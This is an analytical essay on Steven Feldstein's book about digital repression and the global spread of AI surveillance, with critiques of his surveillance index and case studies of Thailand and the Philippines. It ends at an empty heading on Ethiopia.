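# Steven Feldstein's The Rise of Digital Repression and the Spread of AI Surveillance

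## What digital repression is and why governments use it

In *The Rise of Digital Repression*, Steven Feldstein sets out to explain how governments use digital technology to suppress dissent, and why some do so far more than others. Oxford University Press published the book on 27 April 2021, and it won the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order in 2023. Feldstein worked at the US Agency for International Development and on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before serving as a deputy assistant secretary in the US State Department's bureau for democracy, human rights and labor from 2014 to 2017. He then taught at Boise State University, and now directs the programme on democracy, conflict and governance at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

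The idea for the book came from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. In the opening pages, which Princeton Alumni Weekly reprinted, Feldstein describes learning in 2017 that the authorities there were collecting DNA from the region's entire Uyghur population, monitoring messages and calls, and recording SIM cards, number plates and passports at checkpoints. He came to see this as part of a much wider trend, but he does not believe that technology has fully upended the balance between citizen and government.

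Ten years earlier, the common expectation was that phones and social media would help citizens organise against their rulers. The political scientist Larry Diamond called this "liberation technology" in 2010, and the uprisings of 2011 in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya seemed to prove him right. Governments also learned from the uprisings. *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* (Kerr, 2023) describes how many autocracies stopped seeing the internet as a source of growth and began to see it as a threat to their survival. In Russia this change took about four years. President Dmitry Medvedev had a Twitter account and toured Silicon Valley in 2010, but by 2014 President Vladimir Putin was calling the internet a "CIA project". By 2019 Diamond had also changed his mind, and wrote that democrats were in a race to keep cyberspace from becoming an arena of total surveillance and control.

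### The definition and the five techniques

Feldstein said in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that his book defines digital repression as "the use of information and communications technology to surveil ..." individuals or groups to deter "specific activities or beliefs that challenge the state".

Whether a use of technology counts as digital repression depends mainly on its purpose. Police who use a camera to find a stolen car fall outside the definition, but they meet it if they use the same camera to list who came to a rally. Nobody can tell from a sales contract which way a camera will be used, so it is hard to measure repression by counting equipment.

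Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, had used a narrower wording, in which the state must also "inflict a penalty on a target". The book drops the penalty and adds manipulation. So when a government pays people to bury a critic under cheerful posts, it now counts, even though nobody goes to jail and the critic's own post stays up. (His 2019 table of techniques already listed disinformation, so the wording was catching up with the list.)

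The book sorts methods of digital repression into five groups. Of these, surveillance relies on the most technology. In Xinjiang, the authorities run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines camera footage, data from devices that eavesdrop on wireless networks, scans of identity cards and number plates, and health, bank and legal records. Software searches this data for patterns the authorities consider threatening. When it flags someone, security forces detain that person for questioning.

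Censorship blocks or removes material, as when Nigeria banned Twitter in 2021. Social manipulation and disinformation involve spreading false or misleading material through channels that stay open. In his chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), Feldstein gives the example of Brazil, where blocking websites would provoke a public backlash. Politicians including Jair Bolsonaro, then president, used disinformation instead, and false claims about corruption, Covid and cannibalism circulated widely around the 2022 election.

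An internet shutdown cuts people's connection to the internet. Ogden and Hagen cite Iran, which shut down the internet and disrupted Instagram and WhatsApp during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in 2022. Persecution of online users means targeting individuals for what they post. In 2020, Thai authorities arrested and harassed internet users and pro-democracy leaders who had criticised the monarchy.

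These groups overlap, as Feldstein told USIP. "Flooding", where a mass of pro-government posts drowns out a critic, is both disinformation and censorship. The 2019 table had six groups rather than five, with a separate column for cyberattacks and hacking. The overlap was worse there, because spyware was listed under surveillance and intrusion attacks under hacking, so a hacked phone could fit in either. Using five groups reduces this overlap, but an attack that merely knocks an opposition website offline has no obvious place and would have to count as a kind of censorship.

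### The dictator's digital dilemma

Rulers hold back surprisingly often, even though they have many tools for digital repression. Feldstein explains why in *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, an excerpt from the book. Internet access helps the economy grow and attracts investors, and it shows autocrats what the public is angry about, which they otherwise find hard to learn. But it also helps opponents find each other and organise protests. If a ruler filters or cuts the network, that danger falls, but the ruler loses investment and information, and the middle class that lives off the digital economy may turn hostile. Since every level of restriction has drawbacks, rulers look for one whose drawbacks they can tolerate.

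The idea of this dilemma is older than Feldstein's book. Kerr dates it to the late 2000s and early 2010s, when researchers were trying to explain why many autocracies censored the internet less than they censored other media. Feldstein's contribution is more a list of ways governments can escape the dilemma.

China has found the best way to control information while keeping the internet's economic benefits. When Google and others resisted its censorship rules, the Communist Party nurtured domestic platforms that would obey, such as Baidu and WeChat. It also tolerates many complaints online, which gives people an outlet and officials an ongoing record of grievances and who holds them. Few other countries have the market or technology industry to copy this, so they limit access instead. Ethiopia kept its telecom company under state ownership and slowed or limited access for political reasons.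 Paul Biya, Cameroon's long-time ruler, shut down the internet in the restive English-speaking region but left it running in the rest of the country, where his support lies. Thailand's government blocks websites readily but, as Feldstein said in E-International Relations' *Interview*, refrains from measures that the business community thinks would jeopardise outside investment. Some governments give up on controlling information, keep the network open for investors, and use trolls to attack the opposition.

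Digital repression can fail, and Feldstein points to Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia, where online protest movements prevailed. His explanation is that nearly all the techniques except shutdowns build control slowly, over years, and may be of little help once a crowd has formed and news is spreading within minutes. He still thinks the overall trend favours governments.

The trade-off governments face also changes over time. According to Kerr, censorship and surveillance systems became affordable on the world market during the 2010s, and democracies stopped agreeing on what decent internet policy was, so governments faced weaker consequences for breaking the old norms. Kerr also warns that the model treats policy as the deliberate choice of one rational actor, and can leave out decentralised decisions, inherited habits and policies copied from other states.

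Another weakness is that the dilemma can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Thailand's decision to leave the internet on can be explained by the harm a shutdown would do, and Iran's decision to turn it off by a greater fear of the protests. Predicting a government's choice requires a separate measure of that harm, such as the country's dependence on foreign money. Feldstein has something like this for Thailand, where business opinion directly influences the decision, and the model is most convincing there.

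### What pushes a government towards repression

The dilemma explains why governments hold back from digital repression. Feldstein names four factors that drive them to use it: how much a government already represses its people, who leads it, what the state can carry out, and how far its technology has developed. The underlying motive is to stay in office.

Feldstein gives most weight to whether a government is already repressive. He told E-International Relations that "bad governments will seek to do bad things" with whatever instruments they can get. He told USIP that censoring political speech, banning parties and stopping groups from organising are "causally related" to digital repression. A government that bans parties will probably block websites too, but causation is much harder to establish. Both could follow from the same wish to stay in power, which is the motive Feldstein gives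 in the book.

How much a government gains from digital tools depends on its capacity to use them. Feldstein thinks digital technology can transform the state's ability to track opponents and stop protests in China or Russia, which have large and capable security services. Bangladesh and Uganda can buy much of the same equipment but get less from it, because they lack disciplined forces, clear lines of command and trained people who can interpret the data and act on it. A country's technological development also limits what its government can do. Feldstein thought weak broadband was the most likely reason for the slow uptake of AI surveillance in sub-Saharan Africa. Leaders mostly influence the choice of method. Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, for example, relied on distorting what people read online. Feldstein ranks these domestic factors above China's exports.

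Feldstein has wavered on whether the technology is neutral. In 2019 he called AI surveillance "value neutral", but in a later interview he said technology was neither good nor bad, "nor neutral". The difference matters little, because on either view the harm starts with a government's motives.

Regime type runs through the whole argument, and Feldstein takes his four classes from V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems:

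- In a closed autocracy the chief executive faces no election, or none with real competition.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but irregularities or limits on parties keep them below democratic standards.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, along with freedom of association and expression.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that check the executive, protection of individual liberties, and the rule of law.

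In 2019 Feldstein borrowed these names but assigned countries to them by averaging their scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit on what is in effect a ten-point scale, with cut-offs at 2.5, 5 and 8. This can produce odd results. Venezuela was classed as a closed autocracy even though it held a presidential election, much disputed, in 2018, while Russia and Thailand were classed as electoral autocracies. Such oddities hardly matter for broad comparisons, but they might when studying a country near a cut-off.

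Autocracies use digital repression far more than liberal democracies do, and weak democracies use a fair amount of it. Feldstein told USIP that democracies in general prefer manipulating information to mass surveillance or filtering. India is a large exception. Ogden and Hagen report that 29 countries carried out 155 internet shutdowns in 2020, and that India, an electoral democracy in Feldstein's 2019 classification, accounted for 109 of them.

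### Why AI appeals to autocrats

Feldstein had worked out most of his case about AI before the book appeared. He first argues that AI saves labour. Traditional surveillance relies on people to follow suspects and listen to calls, who need salaries and get tired. Software takes over much of the watching, so a state can watch more people for less money. Feldstein (2019) also stresses in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* that AI makes other tools more useful. For example, one Malaysian police force planned to use software to compare faces in body camera video with a central database, so that the cameras could pick out wanted people in a crowd.

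Rulers also worry about the loyalty of their security forces. A ruler needs a force strong enough to put down an uprising, but a force that strong can also remove the ruler. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving the orders and the people carrying them out want different things. If machines do more of the surveillance, the ruler depends on fewer people who might turn against the regime. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019), Feldstein listed this first among AI's three advantages to autocrats, before low cost and effectiveness against challengers from outside the regime.

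The loyalty argument is weaker for arrests because, even in Xinjiang, software picks the name but officers still make the arrest. A ruler can employ fewer informers and analysts but still needs armed men, who are the ones who stage coups. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an essay written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, distinguishes two possible uses of AI that Feldstein treats as one, replacing subordinates and monitoring them more closely. Monitoring seems better suited to preventing coups, since a system that flags a change in a local official's spending or meetings could presumably do the same for a general. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) now list the three advantages as scale, speed and efficiency, leaving out loyalty, and add that activists also gain from AI.

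The last attraction is deterrence. Citizens cannot know whether a program is reading their messages or tracking their movements, so many will censor themselves, and the state gets obedience without violence. Because this depends on what people believe, a system can deter them even if it is inaccurate. Feldstein cites an independent report that found an error rate of 81 percent in the facial recognition used by London's Metropolitan Police, but a protester who has never heard of that figure may still stay at home. His evidence for the deterrent effect is thin, though, because he supports it with a forecast by Nicholas Wright in *Foreign Affairs* rather than a measurement of how people behaved.

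### Two reviews and an objection

Anita Gohdes (2022), a political scientist at the Hertie School, reviewed the book in *Perspectives on Politics*. Carnegie's page for the book quotes her calling it "the most detailed stocktaking of the various aspects of digital repression to date" and recommending it especially to newcomers. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, and these praise the book's coverage rather than its explanation of digital repression.

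Espen Geelmuyden Rød, of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is more critical. Feldstein draws on Rød's work with Nils Weidmann about the internet and protest in autocracies. Rød finds the account of the techniques illuminating and the case studies thought-provoking, though they leave him wondering about stable autocracies and mature democracies. He does not see why the book puts AI and big data in a separate chapter near the end, in the part about the future, since both "are also part of current political repression".

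He is right about the facts, as Feldstein's own work shows. The book opens with Xinjiang, where algorithms were already sorting people for detention. In 2019 Feldstein had written that AI surveillance was no "standalone instrument" and listed it in the same column of his table as phone tapping. He had also called AI relevant to censorship and disinformation. The Signal (2023) reported that Russian authorities first used AI to identify and detain people who had joined demonstrations, and after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine began intercepting protesters before they could demonstrate.

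Rød's objection holds, although Feldstein has a defence based on measurement. The AI chapter contains his index of which countries have AI surveillance, and having a system is different from using it to repress. Combining that index with his scores for actual repression would have blurred the difference. But he could have kept the two sets of numbers apart without leaving AI until after the chapters on Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia. Because of that order, readers reach the claims about cost, loyalty and deterrence only after the case studies that might have tested them.

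## Counting AI surveillance and its suppliers

The book's AI chapter draws on the surveillance index, which Feldstein first published in a Carnegie working paper in September 2019. For each of 176 countries, Feldstein asked whether public sources documented AI surveillance by the government, which types it used and which companies supplied them. One full-time researcher and some volunteers worked through news reports, company documents, academic articles and campaign groups' reports for him, mostly from 2017 to 2019.

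The team ranked these sources in three tiers of reliability: major publications such as the *Financial Times* and the *Economist*, then large national media, then blogs and other web articles, which it counted only when several other sources agreed with them. It left eight countries, including Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, out of the index because the evidence was circumstantial or anecdotal. It marked each included country yes or no for three technologies: safe cities, facial recognition and smart policing.

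### How the technologies work

In a safe city project, cameras and sensors across a town send data to a police command centre. Software there combines the footage with criminal records, number plates and other government databases, so that operators can follow an incident and direct officers to it. In Nairobi, Huawei installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems, and the command centre supports more than 9,000 officers in 195 police stations. Greitens (2020), in the Brookings Institution paper *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, describes these projects as layered, with one company providing the core platform and others adding to it. Some cities reportedly mix Chinese and Western layers.

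Facial recognition software maps the distinctive features of a face and compares them with images in a database. Some systems don't identify individuals and only estimate the composition or mood of a crowd. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 127 algorithms between 2014 and 2018 and found that the rate at which they failed to find a matching photograph in a database fell from 4 percent to 0.2 percent. Accuracy still depends heavily on conditions such as the weather and the sharpness of the database image, and errors are more common for women and people with darker skin.

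Smart policing covers software that searches police data for patterns, including programs that predict crime. PredPol, which more than 60 American police departments used in 2019, trains on two to five years of a city's past crimes and adds new ones every day. It marks areas as small as 500 by 500 feet with red boxes on a map where it predicts more crime. If the police have spent years making arrests in one neighbourhood, the program will direct more patrols there, regardless of how much crime occurs elsewhere.

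Feldstein left out cloud computing, internet-connected devices and automated border gates. Surveillance systems often need the cloud, but so does email.

### What a yes leaves out

A yes means only that somebody has documented the technology in that country, so China and Malta count equally. Feldstein decided against scoring how heavily governments used their systems, because so little was known that the scores would have reflected the researchers' own bias.

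Feldstein did not judge whether the surveillance was legal either. Under international human rights law, surveillance must be permitted by a published law, be necessary and proportionate, and serve a legitimate interest. Assessing this for 176 countries would require information that governments deliberately hide. For the same reason, the index does not link any system to a harm.

A country can be counted as using AI surveillance even if its system doesn't work. Feldstein's 2022 essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* gives the example of Lahore, Pakistan, which installed 8,000 cameras in 2016. Crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next few years. A smart city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years of legal and logistical problems.

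### From 75 countries to 97

In 2019 Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied, or 43 percent. Surprisingly, it was more common in liberal democracies (51 percent) than in closed autocracies (37 percent) or the two regime types in between (41 percent each). He concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which governments adopt the technology.

However, the gap between 51 and 37 percent depends on only a few countries. The country table lists ten closed autocracies, which implies a total of 27 in the world, so four more in the table would have closed the gap. A search of public sources is also most likely to miss cases in closed autocracies, where local journalists can't report freely on the police. The figures show that democracies use a lot of AI surveillance, but they are weak evidence that democracies use more of it than dictatorships.

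Military spending looked like a better predictor. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces in 2018, 40 had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126. But this ranking uses total spending, so large and rich countries rank near the top, and they can also afford surveillance technology. Feldstein recognised that big military spenders tend to have stronger economies, and suggested that later research look at internal security budgets instead.

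*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 of 179 countries, or 54 percent.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 176 | 179 |
| Any AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

The rise from 43 to 54 percent does not measure how quickly governments adopted the technology. The update added social media surveillance, in which software scans millions of online posts, so a country with only that technology would have been counted in 2022 but not in 2019. The published totals do not show how many countries this affected. Since 78 countries had facial recognition, the 2022 total for the original three technologies must be between 78 and 97, or 44 to 54 percent. Newer sources also inflate the rise, because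 a system that a city installed in 2016 but a newspaper first described in 2020 looks new. All three original categories grew, so governments probably did buy more, but these totals cannot show how much more.

A comparison in the 2019 paper has the same problem. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of the 65 countries it assessed up to May 2018. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of those countries and wrote that the number "has risen". Part of that rise must come from the two teams searching in different ways.

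Of the 97 countries in the update, 52 were democracies. This count uses V-Dem's own classes instead of the averaged scores used in 2019, so the regime figures for the two years are not comparable. In his 2022 essay, Feldstein worried most about 67 "swing states", partly open countries with weak courts or legislatures. Of these, 44 (66 percent) already had AI surveillance.

### Cameras the index missed

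In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the video surveillance research firm IPVM objected that AI cameras were far more widespread than the 2019 index suggested. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its range and sold it in almost every country. Anyone in the United States could go online and buy the same facial recognition model that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang. Yet Feldstein's chart of suppliers put Huawei far ahead and showed Hikvision supplying only one more country than the Japanese company NEC. IPVM thought this was largely because Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better.

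Feldstein replied that he wanted to record government use at scale. He argued that little can be learned from a police department with a few standalone cameras, but much more from a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre. That is a fair defence of his count of countries, but not of his ranking of companies. If Huawei builds and publicises a safe city, the cameras may come from a supplier that doesn't appear in the sources.

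IPVM also found sources that should not have been counted. Some described ordinary cameras with no AI, including equipment from the Swedish firm Axis in 2009, and one Canadian source was about a private shopping mall. Feldstein removed the mall from the database and corrected the Axis entries. Because the 2019 index had errors in both directions, its count of "at least seventy-five" was not strictly a minimum.

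Feldstein had already acknowledged much of this in the paper. He warned that Huawei had an incentive to advertise its abilities while other companies kept documents out of public view, and that it was hard to tell real use of AI from speculation. These warnings are in tension with the summary's claim that "no other company comes close" to Huawei.

### Who sells it and who pays

The index linked Chinese companies to AI surveillance in 63 countries, and Huawei alone to at least 50. US companies were present in 32, led by IBM with 11, the data analysis company Palantir with nine and Cisco with six. NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, was present in 14. Greitens counted only integrated police platforms, excluding cities that had merely bought Chinese cameras, and still found Chinese systems in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. This also suggests that Feldstein's first count was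 low.

Chinese state loans help explain these sales. In Mauritius, the Chinese government provided long-term finance on condition that Chinese firms did the work, and the Mauritian government then brought in Huawei to build its safe city. Feldstein thought Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have obtained the technology without such help. Greitens describes a 2018 agreement for 12,000 cameras in the Philippines. China Eximbank, a state bank, was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos needed, or 94 percent.

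Huawei has also done much more than deliver equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* found that its technicians in Uganda and Zambia helped officials spy on political opponents, and that its employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to travel to Algiers to study the company's video system there. Uganda later bought a similar system for $126 million.

Buyers who have a choice of suppliers rarely rely on one country. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build safe cities, the British arms manufacturer BAE had sold mass surveillance systems, NEC supplied facial recognition cameras and Google was setting up cloud servers. Such a government could replace a supplier that withdrew, which limits what either Beijing or Washington can achieve by refusing to sell. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argues that most governments still want a range of technologies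 without aligning strictly with either power.

In a rough comparison, membership in China's Belt and Road Initiative made no visible difference to whether a country had AI surveillance. Feldstein saw "considerable overlap" between the initiative and the technology because 36 of 86 member countries had it, but that is 42 percent, almost the same as the 43 percent for all 176 countries.

The paper also gives 36 as the number of members with *Chinese* AI surveillance. Both statements can be true only if every member with AI surveillance got some of it from China. If 36 counts only the members with Chinese technology, the share of members with any AI surveillance could be well above 42 percent, and the check would fail. Even then, the link to Chinese sales looks modest, because members make up 57 percent of the countries with Chinese technology and 49 percent of all the countries in the index.

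### Buyers' demand or a Chinese plan

Feldstein ranks domestic politics above Chinese exports as a cause of digital repression. Greitens framed the same question as "push" from China versus "pull" from the buyer, and found evidence of both. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy made little difference.

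Beraja, Kao and colleagues built on Feldstein's dataset to compile a much larger one for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They started with the 1,300 items in his bibliography and confirmed that 313 referred to an international AI deal. They then searched company websites, news coverage and a financial database, bringing the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. Their count is broader than Feldstein's because it includes sales to private businesses, but it fits IPVM's complaint that the technology had spread further than he found.

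China's deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and everyone else, much as Feldstein had said. But mature democracies are richer on average and buy more advanced technology of every sort. To allow for this, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods that China exports, using this model:

$$\text{trade}_{js} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_j + \beta_2 S_s + \beta_3 (A_j \times S_s) + \text{controls}$$

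Here trade is 1 if China sold technology *s* to country *j* and 0 if it did not. *A* is 1 for an autocracy or weak democracy, *S* is 1 for surveillance AI, and the controls include the buyer's GDP and its distance from China. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more likely autocracies and weak democracies are to buy China's surveillance AI, beyond any difference in their purchases of its other technology. The estimate is 0.22, or 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points. The estimate for US exports is close to zero.

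This does not overturn Feldstein's claim that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption. When Beraja and colleagues pooled all exporting countries, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely to import surveillance AI as mature democracies of similar wealth. Regime type does predict whether a country buys from China, which Feldstein's simple counts could not show.

The timing of purchases is the best evidence for demand. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest goes with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese AI deal in the same year. There is no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Deals planned by Beijing would probably not track protests in other countries, but Chinese companies might seek out governments facing unrest. The estimates are only just distinguishable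 from chance, so they need confirmation from other data.

Beraja and colleagues found no sign that recipients of Chinese aid buy more of the technology, as they should if China were using money to push it. Carter and Carter seem to disagree in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid drove them, while regime type did not. But they took the projects from AidData, the research project that also supplied Beraja and colleagues' figures on Chinese aid. Its database was built to track Chinese money abroad, so it will tend to include Huawei projects in places where that money has already gone. Carter and Carter also cover telecommunications in general, so the result from Beraja and colleagues is more relevant to AI surveillance.

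Carter and Carter do support Feldstein on what happens after the sale. For each country that received Huawei technology, they used data from countries without it to estimate how much digital repression there would have been otherwise. In autocracies, the transfers increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the targeting of people for what they posted online. They found none of these effects in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws, courts and campaign groups that limit these practices.

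Newer evidence makes it harder to dismiss the idea of a Chinese plan. Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026) counted at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security had signed with as many as 74 countries since 2006. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outreach by China's internal security agencies is becoming central to the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's effort to win foreign support for an idea of security centred on protecting the regime. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes a September 2025 leak that revealed how China also exports its censorship technology.

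So China has a strategy for working with foreign police forces, and it probably helps Chinese companies find customers. But an agreement between two governments does not show which of them asked first, and none of these figures measures camera sales. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that buyers have their own ambitions and that Beijing's promotion shapes what they adopt. That fits the evidence better than a simple ranking of the two factors. Local demand seems to explain who buys and when, and Chinese policy helps to explain why a Chinese company is there to sell.

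Feldstein may still be right that demand matters more than supply, but nobody has measured the two against each other. Doing so would require better data on prices. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies, and they had contract values for only about 5 percent of deals. Among those, the median contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese suppliers and $21.5 million for suppliers from other countries, but there was no record of how many cameras the money bought.

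## Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia

Feldstein also did field research on digital repression in Thailand in May 2019, then in the Philippines, and in Ethiopia in February 2020. Each country has a chapter in the book. He came to much the same conclusion in all three: governments repress for domestic reasons, and China matters less than the amount of Chinese equipment suggests.

### Thailand

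The Thai army seized power in 2014, and the coup's leader, Prayuth Chan-ocha, remained prime minister until 2023. Feldstein found the government both lenient and harsh, as he explains on page 99 of the book, which The Page 99 Test's blog post *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"* (2021) reprints. Most Thais have access to a wide range of information, especially compared with people under similar regimes nearby, and both activists and officials told him "we are not China". The government blocks some websites, mainly over the monarchy, gambling or pornography, and monitors influential users, but it generally leaves everyone else alone.

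People whom the government sees as a threat get very different treatment. Men with pipes beat the activist Anurak Jeantawanicha over Facebook posts about planned protests, and four men with baseball bats put another activist, Sirawith Seritiwat, in hospital the evening before a rally. Leaving the country did not always protect critics. Gunmen abducted Wanchalearm Satsaksit, a critic of the military and the monarchy, in Cambodia. Three more activists vanished on a trip to Vietnam, and someone attacked the academic Pavin Chachavalpongpun with a chemical spray at home in Japan. Feldstein cites these cases as evidence that the regime is taking an increasingly hard line. But he describes the gunmen only as unidentified and the men with pipes only as "pro-government", so the state's role in the attacks remains unproven.

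The government more routinely uses the law. Insulting the king already carried up to 15 years in prison, and defamation was also a crime. Since 2017 the government has added provisions against actions that offend public morals or threaten national security or public order, which are broad enough to cover most kinds of dissent. Before that, its agents relied more on "door knocking", an informal way of watching and silencing people. Feldstein (2020), in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, uses Thailand to argue that the main tools for restricting speech are legal, even where technology helps.

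Volunteers do much of the searching in Thailand. Royalist groups such as Social Sanction and the Rubbish Collection Organization run Facebook pages where they expose people they accuse of insulting the monarchy, so that others can bully them. They also report suspects to the police. Their targets include journalists, scholars and members of Future Forward, an opposition party. The government has reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts", whose tasks include surveillance. AI's ability to save labour is less attractive when supporters already do so much of this work for free.

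Thai officials played down China's role. Korkit Danchaivichit, of the national telecommunications regulator, told Feldstein that Thailand was still a kingdom because "we compromise, we negotiate, and we balance". An Interior Ministry official said that China "hasn't offered any AI" and that Thais had to ask for it. Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a technology expert who ran a research institute in Bangkok, thought the idea of a smart city was "a joke". A minister had boasted to him about a project in Phuket and talked of tracking tourists with wristbands, but the project provided only free Wi-Fi.

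Yet the 2019 surveillance index lists three Chinese companies, Huawei, ZTE and Megvii, among Thailand's suppliers. The official and the index can both be right if Thai agencies approached the companies first. But an official has an obvious reason to present a purchase as a Thai decision, particularly to someone who used to work at the US State Department. Interviews are also a poor way to detect imitation. In USIP's *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021), Feldstein says China gives would-be authoritarians a model to watch and learn from. A government can copy that model without buying anything, and its officials may not admit or even notice that they are copying it.

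The Thai establishment treats many more people as a threat now than it did at the time of the fieldwork. In 2020 young protesters openly demanded reform of the monarchy. Move Forward, the successor to Future Forward, won the most seats in the 2023 election after promising to soften the law on insulting the king. The military-appointed senate kept its leader from becoming prime minister, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 2024.

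Pavin, the academic attacked in Japan, has since analysed how the establishment contained this movement. According to a summary by Shorenstein APARC, a research centre at Stanford University, he sees an accommodation between two older parties, Bhumjaithai and the populist Pheu Thai, as co-optation that isolated the progressives. He also describes an effort to return the king to the centre of national life, because his long stays in Germany had let reformers portray him as an absentee. Neither method depends on digital technology, which fits Feldstein's view that digital repression in Thailand is one part of a much older system of control.

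Thailand has also kept its policy of balancing. In 2026 the United States was pressing its allies to choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. American officials drafted a letter to make clear that "you can't have it both ways", according to Thai PBS World's *Thai PM says US AI demands unrelated to tariff talks*. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul responded that Thailand would stay neutral, according to The Standard, a Thai news outlet.

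China sometimes tries to control what people in Thailand can see. Works about Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong were removed from a Bangkok art exhibition or altered after pressure linked to the Chinese embassy, The Standard reported, citing Reuters. In July 2026 the organisers of a Taiwanese film festival alleged that embassy officials had tried to have the name and logo of Taiwan's culture ministry removed from publicity material. These incidents are evidence against a general claim that outsiders have little influence in Thailand. But they concern speech about China, so they do little to explain why Thailand represses its own critics.

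### The Philippines

Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, relied mainly on social manipulation. His government spread false propaganda and used social media to harass and intimidate its critics. Feldstein told USIP that Duterte had "staked his rule" on distorting online information and that surveillance was "a side activity".

Most of this manipulation took place on Facebook. Feldstein asks whether Facebook or the Chinese surveillance companies bore more responsibility for Duterte's digital repression, and he leaves the question open. Facebook clearly mattered more to the method Duterte used. But it offered the same service to everyone, including the people under attack, whereas a company that sells a police surveillance system knows that its customer is the state. The remedies also differ, because a foreign government can restrict camera exports but can hardly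 stop a president's supporters from opening social media accounts.

Facebook's role also complicates Feldstein's general conclusion that domestic causes matter more than foreign ones. He supports it largely by showing how little China contributed. In the Philippines, however, the main outside influence was American. Duterte and his allies supplied the motive, but we can't tell from China's small role whether they could have reached as many people on a more tightly moderated platform.

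Duterte also wanted cameras. He had been mayor of Davao City, which had its own surveillance system, and during the 2016 campaign he held the city up as a model for the country. According to BRI Monitor (2024), the national government then became interested in real-time facial recognition across the country. This led it to sign the 2018 Safe Philippines agreement with China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation for 12,000 cameras. Duterte's enthusiasm for Davao's system came before the Chinese deal, which is some evidence that domestic demand drove it.

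In his 2022 essay, Feldstein wrote that his interviewees described the investment in Chinese surveillance technology as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate but doing little for public safety. By his own argument about deterrence, however, cameras that fail to catch criminals might still help a repressive government by discouraging protest. It is unclear from the interviewees' description whether these cameras would have done so.

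The Philippine Congress blocked the project's funding in early 2019 with a provision in the annual budget. Feldstein cites this as an example of how campaigners and legislators in a democracy can hold up a surveillance project. However, Congress was mainly worried about China. Senator Ralph Recto, who called for an inquiry, asked "could we not do it without China?" (Manila Bulletin, *Huawei project hits snag in Philippines*, 2019). He was open to a surveillance system from another supplier, so the episode is weak evidence that Congress was protecting Filipinos from Duterte.

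By October 2023 the government had scrapped the project, according to BRI Monitor (2023). Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had become president in 2022, and relations with China had worsened over the South China Sea. In 2025 investigators arrested several groups of suspected Chinese spies. PCIJ (2025), an investigative journalism centre, reported that some of the men had photographs of ports and docks on their phones, and applications for tracking them. Investigators said six others had posed as recreational fishermen on an island in Subic Bay to watch ships going in and out.

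The end of Safe Philippines did not mean the end of social manipulation. During the 2022 election, false claims that glorified the dictatorship of Marcos's father circulated widely on social media. This supports Feldstein's judgment that the cameras were secondary, but it suggests that the method did not depend on Duterte personally. In the table of swing states in his 2022 essay, which uses data for 2021, the Philippines has the seventh-highest score of 67 countries on his repression index. (It would be sixth if Colombia's score of 1.09, higher than Iraq's or Pakistan's, is missing a minus sign.)

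### Ethiopia

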